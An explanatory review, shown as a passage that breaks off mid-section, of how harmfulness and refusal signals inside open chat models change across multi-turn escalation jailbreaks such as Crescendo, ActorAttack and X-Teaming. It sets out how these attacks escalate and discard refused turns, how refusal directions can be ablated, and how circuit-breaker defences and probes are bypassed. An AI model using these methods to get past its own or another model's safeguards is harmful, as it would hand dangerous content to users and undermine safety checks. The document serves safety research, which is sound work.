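# How harmfulness and refusal representations change turn by turn in escalation jailbreaks

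## Escalation attacks and how harmfulness and refusal are measured inside a model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. An escalation attack is a jailbreak that takes several turns. The conversation starts harmlessly, each message goes slightly further than the one before, and the last requests something the model would refuse if asked outright.

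When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal computations during an escalation attack. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers disagree about how these patterns change during an attack, partly because they use the same name for different measurements and partly over the models themselves.

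### How the attacks work

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents Crescendo, the best-known escalation attack, which was developed at Microsoft. The attacker opens with a general question related to the goal. Most later messages refer to something the model has just written and ask for a little more of it. The attacker hardly ever has to name the goal, and the model writes most of the sensitive material in the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one.

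If the model refuses, the attacker deletes the refused message and tries another wording, so most of the refusals are missing from the transcripts. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages, with up to ten rounds and ten deletions. On 50 harmful tasks, this version succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. With ten attempts per task, at least one succeeded for 49 of the 50 tasks on GPT-4 and for all 50 on Gemini Pro.

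A small experiment by Russinovich and colleagues shows how much compliance can depend on the model's own earlier text. They used a three-message conversation that gets the open model Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They then measured how likely the model was to begin its last reply with "Sure", which usually means it will comply, or with "I", which usually means it will refuse. The estimated probability of compliance was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the full history was kept but the last message named the swear word indirectly instead of referring back to the model's text. These differences are large, but this is one example with a mild goal, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

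Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, describe an attack that approaches the harmful goal indirectly. ActorAttack (ActorBreaker in the current version of the paper) draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which everything exists within a web of relations and things count as actors just as people do. An attacking model builds a small tree with the harmful goal at its root. The next level contains six types of actor (creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation), and the level below contains particular people, books or movements. The attacking model picks one of these and plans a chain of questions that leads from it to the goal. It writes the whole conversation in advance by predicting the target's replies, and can optionally adjust it to the real ones. A Crescendo attacker can't write the conversation in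 advance because each message depends on what the target has just written.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (normally another language model) scores as having obtained the harmful answer. Ren and colleagues report average rates of 77.7% for their attack and 49.3% for Crescendo across six models. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a team of models that plan the attack, write the messages, score each reply and rewrite messages when the score drops.

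### Hidden states, directions and projections

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state can depend on all the tokens before it but not on later ones, so a state late in a conversation may carry information about everything said so far.

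Chat software adds special tokens around each message to mark where a turn begins and ends. The two positions that matter most here are the instruction-end token, which is the last token of the user's message, and the turn-end token, which closes the user's turn before the model replies. Although the full request is available at both positions, their hidden states hold quite different information.

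How does anyone find "harmfulness" among 4,096 numbers? The standard method is almost embarrassingly simple. Researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones through the model, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

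Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of benign ones, and $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the hidden state that request $x$ produces at layer $\ell$. The difference-of-means direction $v^{(\ell)}$ points from the average benign request towards the average harmful one. The same calculation gives a refusal direction if the two groups are requests that the model refused and requests that it didn't. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes its refusal direction this way.

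To see how far a new hidden state lies along a direction, one takes its projection:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add them up), and the bottom is the length of $v$.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with the average harmful request at (5, 4) and the average benign one at (2, 0). Then $v$ = (3, 4), and its length is 5. At the first turn of a conversation the hidden state is (1, 1), so its projection is (3 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.4. By the fourth turn it is (4, 2), which gives (12 + 8) / 5 = 4.0. The benign average projects to 1.2 and the harmful average to 6.2. The conversation's projection started close to the benign average and moved 2.6 units towards the harmful one, slightly past the midpoint between them at 3.7.

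A projection measures only how far a state extends along the chosen direction, so very different states can have the same projection. In the same example, (8, −1) also projects to 4.0, although it is far from (4, 2). Some researchers instead report cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the hidden state. It depends only on the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine similarity is 0.89 for (4, 2) but only 0.50 for (8, −1). Two studies that use different measures can therefore rank the same states differently.

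The subtraction can also capture differences in topic. If the harmful requests are more often about chemistry than the benign ones, the direction will partly represent chemistry. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) guards against this by matching each of its 100 harmful goals with a benign goal on the same topic.

A direction is specific to the model it was extracted from. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about findings from a single model. They took small models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, and gave them all the same safety training. The rates at which individual jailbreak prompts got past two such models correlated at 0.811, compared with 0.984 for two safety-trained copies of one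 pretrained model. These figures don't directly measure hidden states, but they suggest that an internal explanation of why a jailbreak works on one model may not hold even for a model trained the same way from a different random seed.

### AUROC and probes

AUROC is a common measure of how well a score, such as an example's projection, separates harmful examples from benign ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, if two harmful examples score 4.0 and 2.0 and two benign ones score 3.0 and 1.4, the harmful example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

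AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 1 from all four scores leaves it at 0.75. Harmful and benign conversations could therefore both shift towards the benign end of a scale while the AUROC between them stayed high or even rose. The harmful conversations would still be easy to separate from the benign ones, even though they would look benign by the standard used before the shift.

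A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. It can be a cut-off on a projection or a small neural network that takes all 4,096 numbers as input, and in both cases a boundary determines which label a state gets. Many studies fit their probe or direction on isolated requests and then apply it to conversations. Such a single-turn reference works well on the kind of input it was fitted on, but its boundary may not still indicate harmfulness in the eighth turn of a long conversation. Much of the disagreement about escalation attacks depends on whether it does.

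### From one direction to two

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses. They had more than a correlation to go on, because they intervened on the hidden states. To remove a direction, one subtracts the part of each state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

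where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r}$ were (0.6, 0.8), the state (4, 2) would become (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is zero. Removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

The effect held up reasonably well in a replication reported in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), where removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of benign requests at zero. However, later research has moved away from the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, although steering with any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions,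 each of which can mediate refusal.

A bigger problem for the study of jailbreaks is that harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction between the two groups could represent either property. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by also collecting harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They built one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster these exceptions were closer to.

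It depended on the token. At the instruction-end token, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones. The states grouped by harmfulness, whatever the model then did. At the last token of the prompt the pattern flipped, and the states grouped by whether the model refused. (Zhao and colleagues use the very last token of the prompt. Some chat formats put several markers there, so that isn't always the same token as the turn-end marker that Husieva and Alvarez use.)

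Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions after observing that models refuse far less when the markers after the instruction are deleted, which suggests that refusal forms at those markers. They also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the instruction-end token was the only one where requests grouped by harmfulness in every model they examined.

Clustering alone can't show that a model encodes harmfulness and refusal separately. As the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes, the last token might also encode harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged the odd cases by then. Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states and observing how the output changes. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The two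 directions are nearly perpendicular on Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so this shared effect doesn't mean they are the same.

The test that tells them apart is what Zhao and colleagues call reply inversion. After the user's request they add a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with the instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Now the word that sounds like a refusal is the right answer for a harmless request. This is how the answers change:

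| Request | Answer without steering | Steered on harmfulness | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Steering on harmfulness changes the model's judgement of the request. Steering on the refusal direction produces "No" in both rows, even though "No" in the second row means that a harmful request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction elicits words that express refusal without changing the judgement of harm. A reader of the LessWrong post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues largely agreed, replying that the name is a functional description and that the direction may work in a shallower way than real refusal would. It therefore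 seems sensible to read a low refusal projection as a sign that refusing words are less likely at that point, and to be cautious about reading it as a decision to help.

When Zhao and colleagues tested single-message jailbreaks, the refusal reading was low for every type, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some. In those cases, the model encoded the request as harmful but answered it anyway. A detector they built on the harmfulness reading correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

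According to *HARC* (2026), which studied both directions in five model families, some classes of jailbreak suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction, in each case before the model produces the first token of its reply. Even a single message can therefore lead to a harmful answer through either of two internal changes. An escalation attack could rely on either one, or start with one and finish with the other.

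### Two measurements called "turn by turn"

Husieva and Alvarez track an attack by recording the model's hidden states at the end of each new user message, before the model replies. At turn 1 the input is the first message, and at each later turn it is the whole conversation up to the end of the newest message. From one reading to the next, the history gets longer and the newest message changes, usually to a more explicit one. Either change could cause a rise in the harmfulness reading. Husieva and Alvarez suggest more explicit late messages as one explanation for their results.

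In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) take the final response from a finished Crescendo conversation, which contains the harmful answer, and run it through the model repeatedly with different amounts of the preceding conversation. They start with only the last user message, then include the last two exchanges, then the last three, and so on back to the start. Each time, they measure the share of the response's tokens that a probe classifies as harmful. Because the response stays the same, any change in that share must come from the history.

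The horizontal axis in Bullwinkel and colleagues' plot is also labelled "number of turns", but each step to the right adds older and more innocent material in front of the same answer instead of moving forward in time. A falling curve in their plot would not contradict a rising one from Husieva and Alvarez's method, because theirs concerns a fixed answer that the model has already given, while Husieva and Alvarez's concerns a changing request that the model has yet to answer.

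### Three views of what happens

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that the conversation keeps the model in the part of hidden-state space that a single-turn reference labels benign. On their account, the model therefore represents even the harmful answer as harmless, and the answer gets past circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that retrains a model to push its hidden states on harmful content away from their original direction.

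Husieva and Alvarez hold that harmfulness stays readable, and becomes more so as the attack goes on, while refusal comes apart from it.

The remaining view is that the refusal signal drops in the opening turns and is still low when the harmful request arrives.

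## The view that the conversation keeps the model in a benign region

When a safety-trained model receives a harmful request on its own, its hidden states usually fall among those of other harmful requests, and it refuses. In a July 2025 ICML workshop paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a Crescendo attack succeeds because it keeps the model's hidden states out of that region. No message names anything harmful or explicitly asks for the harmful answer, so the model keeps responding until the conversation contains all the context it needs to write that answer. They think the model represents even the harmful answer as benign. If this is right, the attacker doesn't have to overcome the model's refusal, because nothing in the conversation triggers it.

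This view would explain why an attack can fail when the attacker names the goal in the last message, even though the model has already written most of the material. Russinovich and colleagues saw this in their swear-word example. They also rebuilt the model's previous reply one sentence at a time and measured how likely the model was to comply with the last message. The probability rose as they added sentences, except when a sentence contained a reminder that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the harmless-looking text as a whole.

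Bullwinkel and colleagues say their explanation, in which the model's safety alignment is never triggered, matches the intuition behind Crescendo. The match isn't perfect, because Russinovich and colleagues wrote that the model generates enough related content "to essentially override its safety alignment".

### Whether the messages look harmless one at a time

The view depends partly on the user's messages alone, and other researchers have tested that part. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares single adversarial prompts with whole conversations built from the same harmful intentions. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, extending the attack to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. However, the benchmark groups its prompts by how many turns a successful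 attack needed, so it is hard to tell how much the extra turns themselves widened the gap.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) start from a detector called GradSafe, which adds the word "Sure" after an input and computes a gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers describing how small changes to the model's weights would alter the probability of that compliant opening. Unsafe prompts produce similar gradients, so GradSafe uses the cosine similarity between an input's gradient and an average unsafe gradient as a danger score.

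Automated Crescendo attacks were run on Llama 3.1 8B for 200 harmful goals, and 149 succeeded. The user messages from the successful attacks were scored and compared with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. Scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. When several messages were scored together, the successful attacks ranked below the ordinary chats. Multi-turn jailbreaks written by people were easier to distinguish from the same chats, with an AUROC of 0.76.

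Sheta and colleagues conclude that a successful Crescendo attack keeps the user's side of the conversation close to benign until the model writes the unsafe response. This is good evidence that no single message carries explicit harm. It is weaker evidence about how the model represents the whole conversation, because they removed the model's replies before scoring. They also kept only the highest score from each conversation, which tends to give longer conversations higher scores. The successful attacks averaged about three user messages, while well over half of the WildChat conversations had more, which may partly explain why the attacks scored so low.

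### What circuit breakers do

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to explain a failure of the defence introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary refusal training leaves the model able to write a harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. The circuit-breaker defence is meant to disrupt the internal states that produce such answers, whatever the prompt, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

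They fine-tune a copy of the model on two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies written by an uncensored model. They delete some of the requests and keep only the replies, because a model that sees the request tends to refuse, and then it never enters the states they want to change. The retain set contains ordinary instructional conversations and a collection of prompts for testing whether models refuse too much. For Llama-3 they also add examples of refusals, so that the model doesn't forget how to refuse. The fine-tuning minimises this loss:

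$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}},\, h_{\text{cb}})\big) + c_r\,\lVert g_{\text{orig}} - g_{\text{cb}} \rVert_2$$

Here $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{cb}}$ are the hidden states of the original model and the copy on a harmful example, and $g_{\text{orig}}$ and $g_{\text{cb}}$ are their hidden states on a retain example. The left-hand term shrinks as the copy's state turns away from the original's, and reaches zero when the two are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so turning further doesn't reduce the term any more. The right-hand term penalises any change to the hidden states on the retain set. For Llama-3, $c_s$ falls from 10 to 5 while $c_r$ rises from 0 to 5, so training begins by disrupting harmful states and gradually puts more weight on preserving the retain states. Zou and colleagues apply the loss at layers 10 and 20. Training takes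 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

A model with circuit breakers may refuse a direct harmful request in the normal way, or it may start to answer and then become incoherent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave five such requests to the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it politely refused four. It responded to the fifth with a few broken phrases and then a long string of repeated symbols.

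Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with plain requests and nine kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. With circuit breakers, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. They limited the claim to single-turn conversations, and even there the average may understate the success rate. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to an attack that alters the numerical encoding of the prompt and reached 100% success against circuit-breaker models. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% for their own version of that attack. Replacing that figure with 100% would raise the average from 3.8% to about 13%.

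Crescendo's success rates are far higher than either figure. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT, a Microsoft tool for automated testing, to run 20 Crescendo attacks on each model for each of ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers. The 54.2% and the 3.8% come from different goals and different judges, so it is safer to compare how much the defence reduced each attack's success rate. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of single-turn attacks by nine tenths and that of Crescendo by less than a sixth.

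The benefit also varied widely between goals. Crescendo's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a petrol-bomb manual, barely changed for a methamphetamine recipe (from 23.5% to 23.1%), and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on making a firearm fully automatic. These percentages aren't multiples of five, as they would be with 20 attempts, so some attempts were presumably not counted. With so few attempts per goal, a ten-point difference could easily be chance.

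The benign-region view would explain why circuit breakers fail against Crescendo. Circuit-breaker training redirects hidden states that resemble those in the harmful set and preserves hidden states that resemble those in the retain set. If the answer at the end of a Crescendo conversation produces states like those of an ordinary chat, the defence will not redirect them.

### The same answer with more and more history

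To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues needed conversations in which the jailbreak had definitely succeeded. The automated judges' verdicts didn't always match the researchers' criteria, so the researchers ran five Crescendo attacks by hand against the circuit-breaker model. The goals were the petrol bomb, the methamphetamine recipe, the firearm conversion, a phishing email and a blog post promoting self-harm. All five attacks also worked on the original model.

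They then kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. Let $p_i$ be the user's message at turn $i$ and $r_i$ the model's reply, in a conversation of $n$ turns. To keep the $k$ most recent turns, they start at turn $m = n - k + 1$ and join everything from there onwards into one text:

$$x_k = [\,p_m,\; r_m,\; \ldots,\; p_n,\; r_n\,]$$

In a conversation of four turns, $k = 1$ gives only the fourth message and its reply, and $k = 4$ gives the whole conversation. They run the input through the model $\mathcal{M}$ and keep the hidden states at layer $\ell$ for the tokens of the final reply only:

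$$\mathcal{R}(k, \mathcal{M}, \ell) = \mathcal{M}^{(\ell)}(x_k)[T_{r_n}]$$

$T_{r_n}$ is the list of positions that the final reply occupies. The output is one vector for each token of that reply.

To classify these vectors, they trained a probe for each model. They ran 2,400 request-and-reply pairs from the circuit breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set through the model, then labelled every reply token "harmful" if it came from the circuit breaker set and "benign" if it came from the retain set. For the original model they used layer 31, the last, because the two sets separate better in later layers. For the circuit-breaker model they used layer 20, where the fine-tuning had acted. Each probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. On the held-out fifth of the data, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% accurate for the circuit-breaker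 model.

Those accuracies may be slightly too high, since Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to have pooled all the tokens before splitting them at random, so tokens from one reply could be in both the training and test data. Zou and colleagues provide better evidence that such a probe is useful. They had trained an almost identical one on the same two kinds of data and used it to halt a reply as soon as any token looked harmful. It reduced average attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8% across five test conditions, so it caught real single-turn attacks.

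In both models, the share of tokens in the Crescendo answers that the probe labelled harmful tended to fall as $k$ grew and the model saw more exchanges before the same answer. The sharpest fall usually came between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. With the full conversation, the answer's tokens were closer to the benign data than to the harmful data. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content and left the answer unchanged, the harmful share consistently rose.

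The firearm conversation didn't show the sharp fall between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit breaker set may not contain harmful examples of that kind. This is plausible because when Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection depended largely on how close the tested harm was to the training examples. The firearm goal was also the only one of the ten on which Crescendo did better against the circuit-breaker model. But this explanation raises the possibility that the probe partly measures resemblance to a particular collection of harmful texts, and that an answer can look benign just because it is unlike them.

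Bullwinkel and colleagues also plotted the hidden states using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. For the circuit-breaker model, the harmful and benign sets form clearly separate clusters. The Crescendo answers mostly overlap the benign cluster when the full conversation precedes them, and shift towards the harmful cluster when they follow a direct request. For the original model, the two plotted directions account for only 6.7% of the variation. The harmful and benign sets barely separate, and the Crescendo answers are only slightly nearer the benign set. Almost all the evidence for a benign region in the original model therefore comes from the probe.

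### Weaknesses in the argument

The plot for the circuit-breaker model is weaker evidence than it looks. The fine-tuning pushes the model's hidden states on harmful examples away from where they used to be, so a probe trained on those states can do very well just by detecting whether the circuit breaker has activated. Zou and colleagues note that one can detect activation from the hidden states. But Bullwinkel and colleagues chose conversations in which the attack had succeeded, so the circuit breaker can't have stopped the attack in any of them. The probe's "benign" label for the answers therefore adds little beyond the fact that the defence failed. The original model has no circuit breakers, so the fall in its harmful share is more informative about how a normal model represents a Crescendo answer.

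It isn't clear what Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe detects. An uncensored model wrote the harmful examples in its training data, while the benign ones come mostly from instructional chats, so the two sets may differ in style, format and length as well as in harmfulness. A Crescendo answer is typically a helpful explanation that continues a conversation, and it could resemble the benign set for that reason alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how far the probe captures the model's own notion of harmfulness and how far it captures some other difference between the training data and the Crescendo conversations. They reply that any such difference still reveals a gap between single-turn defences and multi-turn attacks. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than that the model represents the harmful answer as harmless.

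The sharp fall between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ could also occur because the conversation becomes coherent again. The last message of a Crescendo attack usually refers back to an earlier reply, which is missing at $k = 1$. Restoring the previous exchange fixes this as well as adding innocent context. In the two conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues plot, the states at $k = 1$ form a cluster of their own. They could have separated the effects of coherence and innocent context by putting an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length in front of the answer, but they report no such test. Their additional tests, which merge the history into one message or hide the model's earlier replies, concern which part of the history matters.

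Husieva and Alvarez object that the study covers five hand-made conversations, one model and one attack, and examines only the tokens of the reply. The circuit-breaker model is a fine-tuned copy of the original, so it hardly counts as a second model. The choice of tokens is the more serious problem for the view as stated, because the model has already complied by the time the reply exists. A model could encode the last request as harmful at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal, then answer it anyway and produce reply tokens that the probe labels benign.

 

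The explanation also covers every turn of the conversation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured only the last reply and did not track the hidden states across turns. They call their account "a possible explanation". *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) offers modest support, based on requests rather than replies. In its two-dimensional plots of 157 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on two Llama-3.1 models, adding dialogue history moved the harmful requests slightly closer to the harmless ones.

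## The view that harmfulness stays readable while refusal separates from it

At its strongest, the view Husieva and Alvarez reached in September 2026 is that the model represents the harm more clearly with every turn of an escalation attack. By the end, its hidden states are easy to tell apart from those of a harmless conversation. Representing harm normally leads the model to refuse, and on this view the attack works because that link fails. This is nearly the opposite of the benign-region view, which holds that the attack works because the conversation keeps the model from representing the harm.

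If this view is right, a monitor could detect the harm in the hidden states during an attack and stop the reply, even when the model doesn't refuse. The view also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some single-message jailbreaks lower the refusal reading but leave the harmfulness reading high.

### The experiment

Husieva and Alvarez ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages. They made 20 attempts at each goal, with at most ten turns per attempt.

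The 100 topic-matched pairs of goals used for fitting come from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The attacks pursued the benign goals too, so the harmful and benign conversations come from the same attacker using the same method, and a direction can't separate them by attack style alone. The pairing helps only by balancing the topics of the two sets, because averaging the differences within pairs gives exactly the same vector as subtracting one set's average from the other's.

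For testing, they took 50 harmful and 50 benign goals from another collection, WildJailbreak. For the harmful goals, they favoured those that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most harmful, and kept those least like the JailbreakBench goals in the same category.

They recorded hidden states at eight layers, at the instruction-end and turn-end tokens, and worked with four directions:

- The single-turn direction is the difference between the harmful and benign goals when the model receives each one as a single message.
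- A depth-matched control checks that a direction isn't simply picking up how far the conversation has gone.
- The final-turn direction is the difference between harmful and benign conversations at their last turn.
- The success-versus-failure direction leaves the benign conversations out. It is the difference between attacks that worked and attacks that didn't, at the turn-end token. A judge scores the final reply from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a success.

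### Rising separability and uneven transfer

Husieva and Alvarez present most of their results as plots, so the patterns are clearer than the exact sizes. Harmful and benign conversations were hard to separate in early turns but became much easier to separate in later ones, for all three attacks and all three models. This improvement was clearest at the turn-end token in the middle and late layers. The harmfulness directions also tended to settle earlier and more consistently than the success-versus-failure direction. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that a model may encode a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds.

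A direction fitted on one attack worked best on that attack and moderately well on the others, with X-Teaming the hardest case, even though the directions from different attacks had fairly low cosine similarity. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the gap between harmful and benign conversations is (4, 1) for one attack and (1, 4) for another. The cosine similarity between the two gaps is 8/17, or 0.47. Along the first attack's direction, its own gap is 4.1 units long and the second attack's gap is 1.9 units, which may still be enough to separate many conversations. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks take different routes through a broader harmfulness subspace and end up with similar success. The differences between the directions could also have a more ordinary cause, such as each attacker's characteristic way of approaching a subject.

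The success-versus-failure direction had a lower AUROC, varied more between layers, and had only a weak cosine similarity with the harmfulness directions. From this, Husieva and Alvarez infer that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate processes throughout an attack. They add that their analysis is correlational and that they haven't tested whether any of these directions causes an attack to succeed.

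### What the rise in separability could mean

Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that the rise may simply reflect more explicit late messages. The test goals make this problem worse because the benign goals aren't matched by topic to the harmful ones. The harmful goals are mostly about topics such as weapons, fraud and hate speech, while the benign ones include the entry fee for the Grand Canyon, rust on an old bike and Captain America's favourite food. A few benign goals touch on darker subjects, such as the meaning of doxxing or Cambodia under Pol Pot. But a direction that detected only sensitive subject matter would still separate most of the harmful conversations from the benign ones, and it would do so better in later turns, as each conversation approached its goal.

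Sheta and colleagues show how much the benign comparison can matter. Their gradient detector's AUROC for attacks written by people was 0.76 against real chats but 0.98 against synthetic ones about cooking, travel and the like. The cut-off that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. (The synthetic chats were also shorter, which probably made them easier to tell from attacks.)

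Probes can learn topics. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, an early-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless collections of text at 0.866. A mid-layer probe detected harm much better, at 0.933, and still separated the harmless collections at 0.792. Husieva and Alvarez's clearest results come from middle and late layers, so topic is unlikely to explain them fully. However, harm doesn't always stay readable, because an attack that adapted to the defences got all 300 of its prompts past the same mid-layer probe.

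Another danger is that a probe learns the quirks of its training set. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on the small model Gemma-3-4b-it was 99.6% accurate on data like its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. Husieva and Alvarez's directions transferred to new goals from a different collection, so this problem doesn't seem to have affected them severely.

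The rise is clearest at the turn-end token, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests the states at the end of the prompt grouped by refusal. The difference between harmful and benign conversations at that token may therefore partly reflect refusal. If so, the model gets closer to refusing as the requests become more explicit, but not close enough to refuse, which is different from refusal separating from harmfulness.

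The final-turn direction may also pick up information that the model doesn't use, because researchers fit it to finished, labelled attacks. Husieva and Alvarez themselves report that harmfulness in conversations is often misaligned with the single-turn direction, so a conversation could look harmful along a direction fitted to conversations but benign along one fitted to isolated requests. If the model's refusals depend mostly on the single-turn direction, both this view and the benign-region view could be partly right.

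### The weaker half of the evidence

The evidence for the claim about refusal is weaker. Husieva and Alvarez call the success-versus-failure direction "refusal-related" for convenience, but they warn in an appendix that it is not "a direct refusal readout". An attack can fail without any refusal, for instance because the model answered vaguely or the attacker drifted from the goal. Many refusals are also missing from the transcripts because Crescendo deletes them.

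The way they built the direction also makes a low cosine similarity likely. Successful and failed attacks both pursue harmful goals, so their shared harmfulness cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The result will line up with the harmfulness direction only if successful and failed attacks differ in how harmful they look.

The weak similarity is still some evidence against the simplest version of the benign-region view, in which attacks succeed mainly by making the request look benign. If that were so, successful attacks should lie closer to the benign side than failed ones, and the two directions should point partly opposite ways. Husieva and Alvarez found little sign of this.

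This is weak evidence, though, because the two directions come from different tokens. In *HARC*, a July 2026 paper, Chua and colleagues computed the difference of means between 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts twice, once at the last token of the instruction and once at a template token after it. Although the prompts were the same, the two directions are nearly perpendicular in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and their cosine similarity is between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues follow Zhao and colleagues in treating the first direction as harmfulness and the second as refusal, which may well be correct. But a low cosine similarity between directions from these two positions is normal even for plain requests that the model refuses, so it can't show that an attack has separated harmfulness from refusal.

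A noisy estimate of the outcome direction would also look nearly perpendicular to everything, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016.

Another possible explanation for the low AUROC is that refusal is spread over many directions. A single direction would then predict refusal poorly even in a model where the judgement of harm fed directly into the decision to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which examines attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply, searched all layers and the first four generated positions and found no single direction that predicted refusal with an AUROC above 0.727. A probe that used the whole hidden state had an AUROC about 0.12 higher, though the sample was only 70 cases.

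### A cleaner test with role-play prompts

The best support for the general view comes from single messages. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took harmful requests from two benchmarks and hand-wrote a benign counterpart to each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They put both versions inside four role-play prompts. Across four models, the role-play cut refusal rates for the harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

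They measured how much of the gap between harmful and benign requests survived the role-play:

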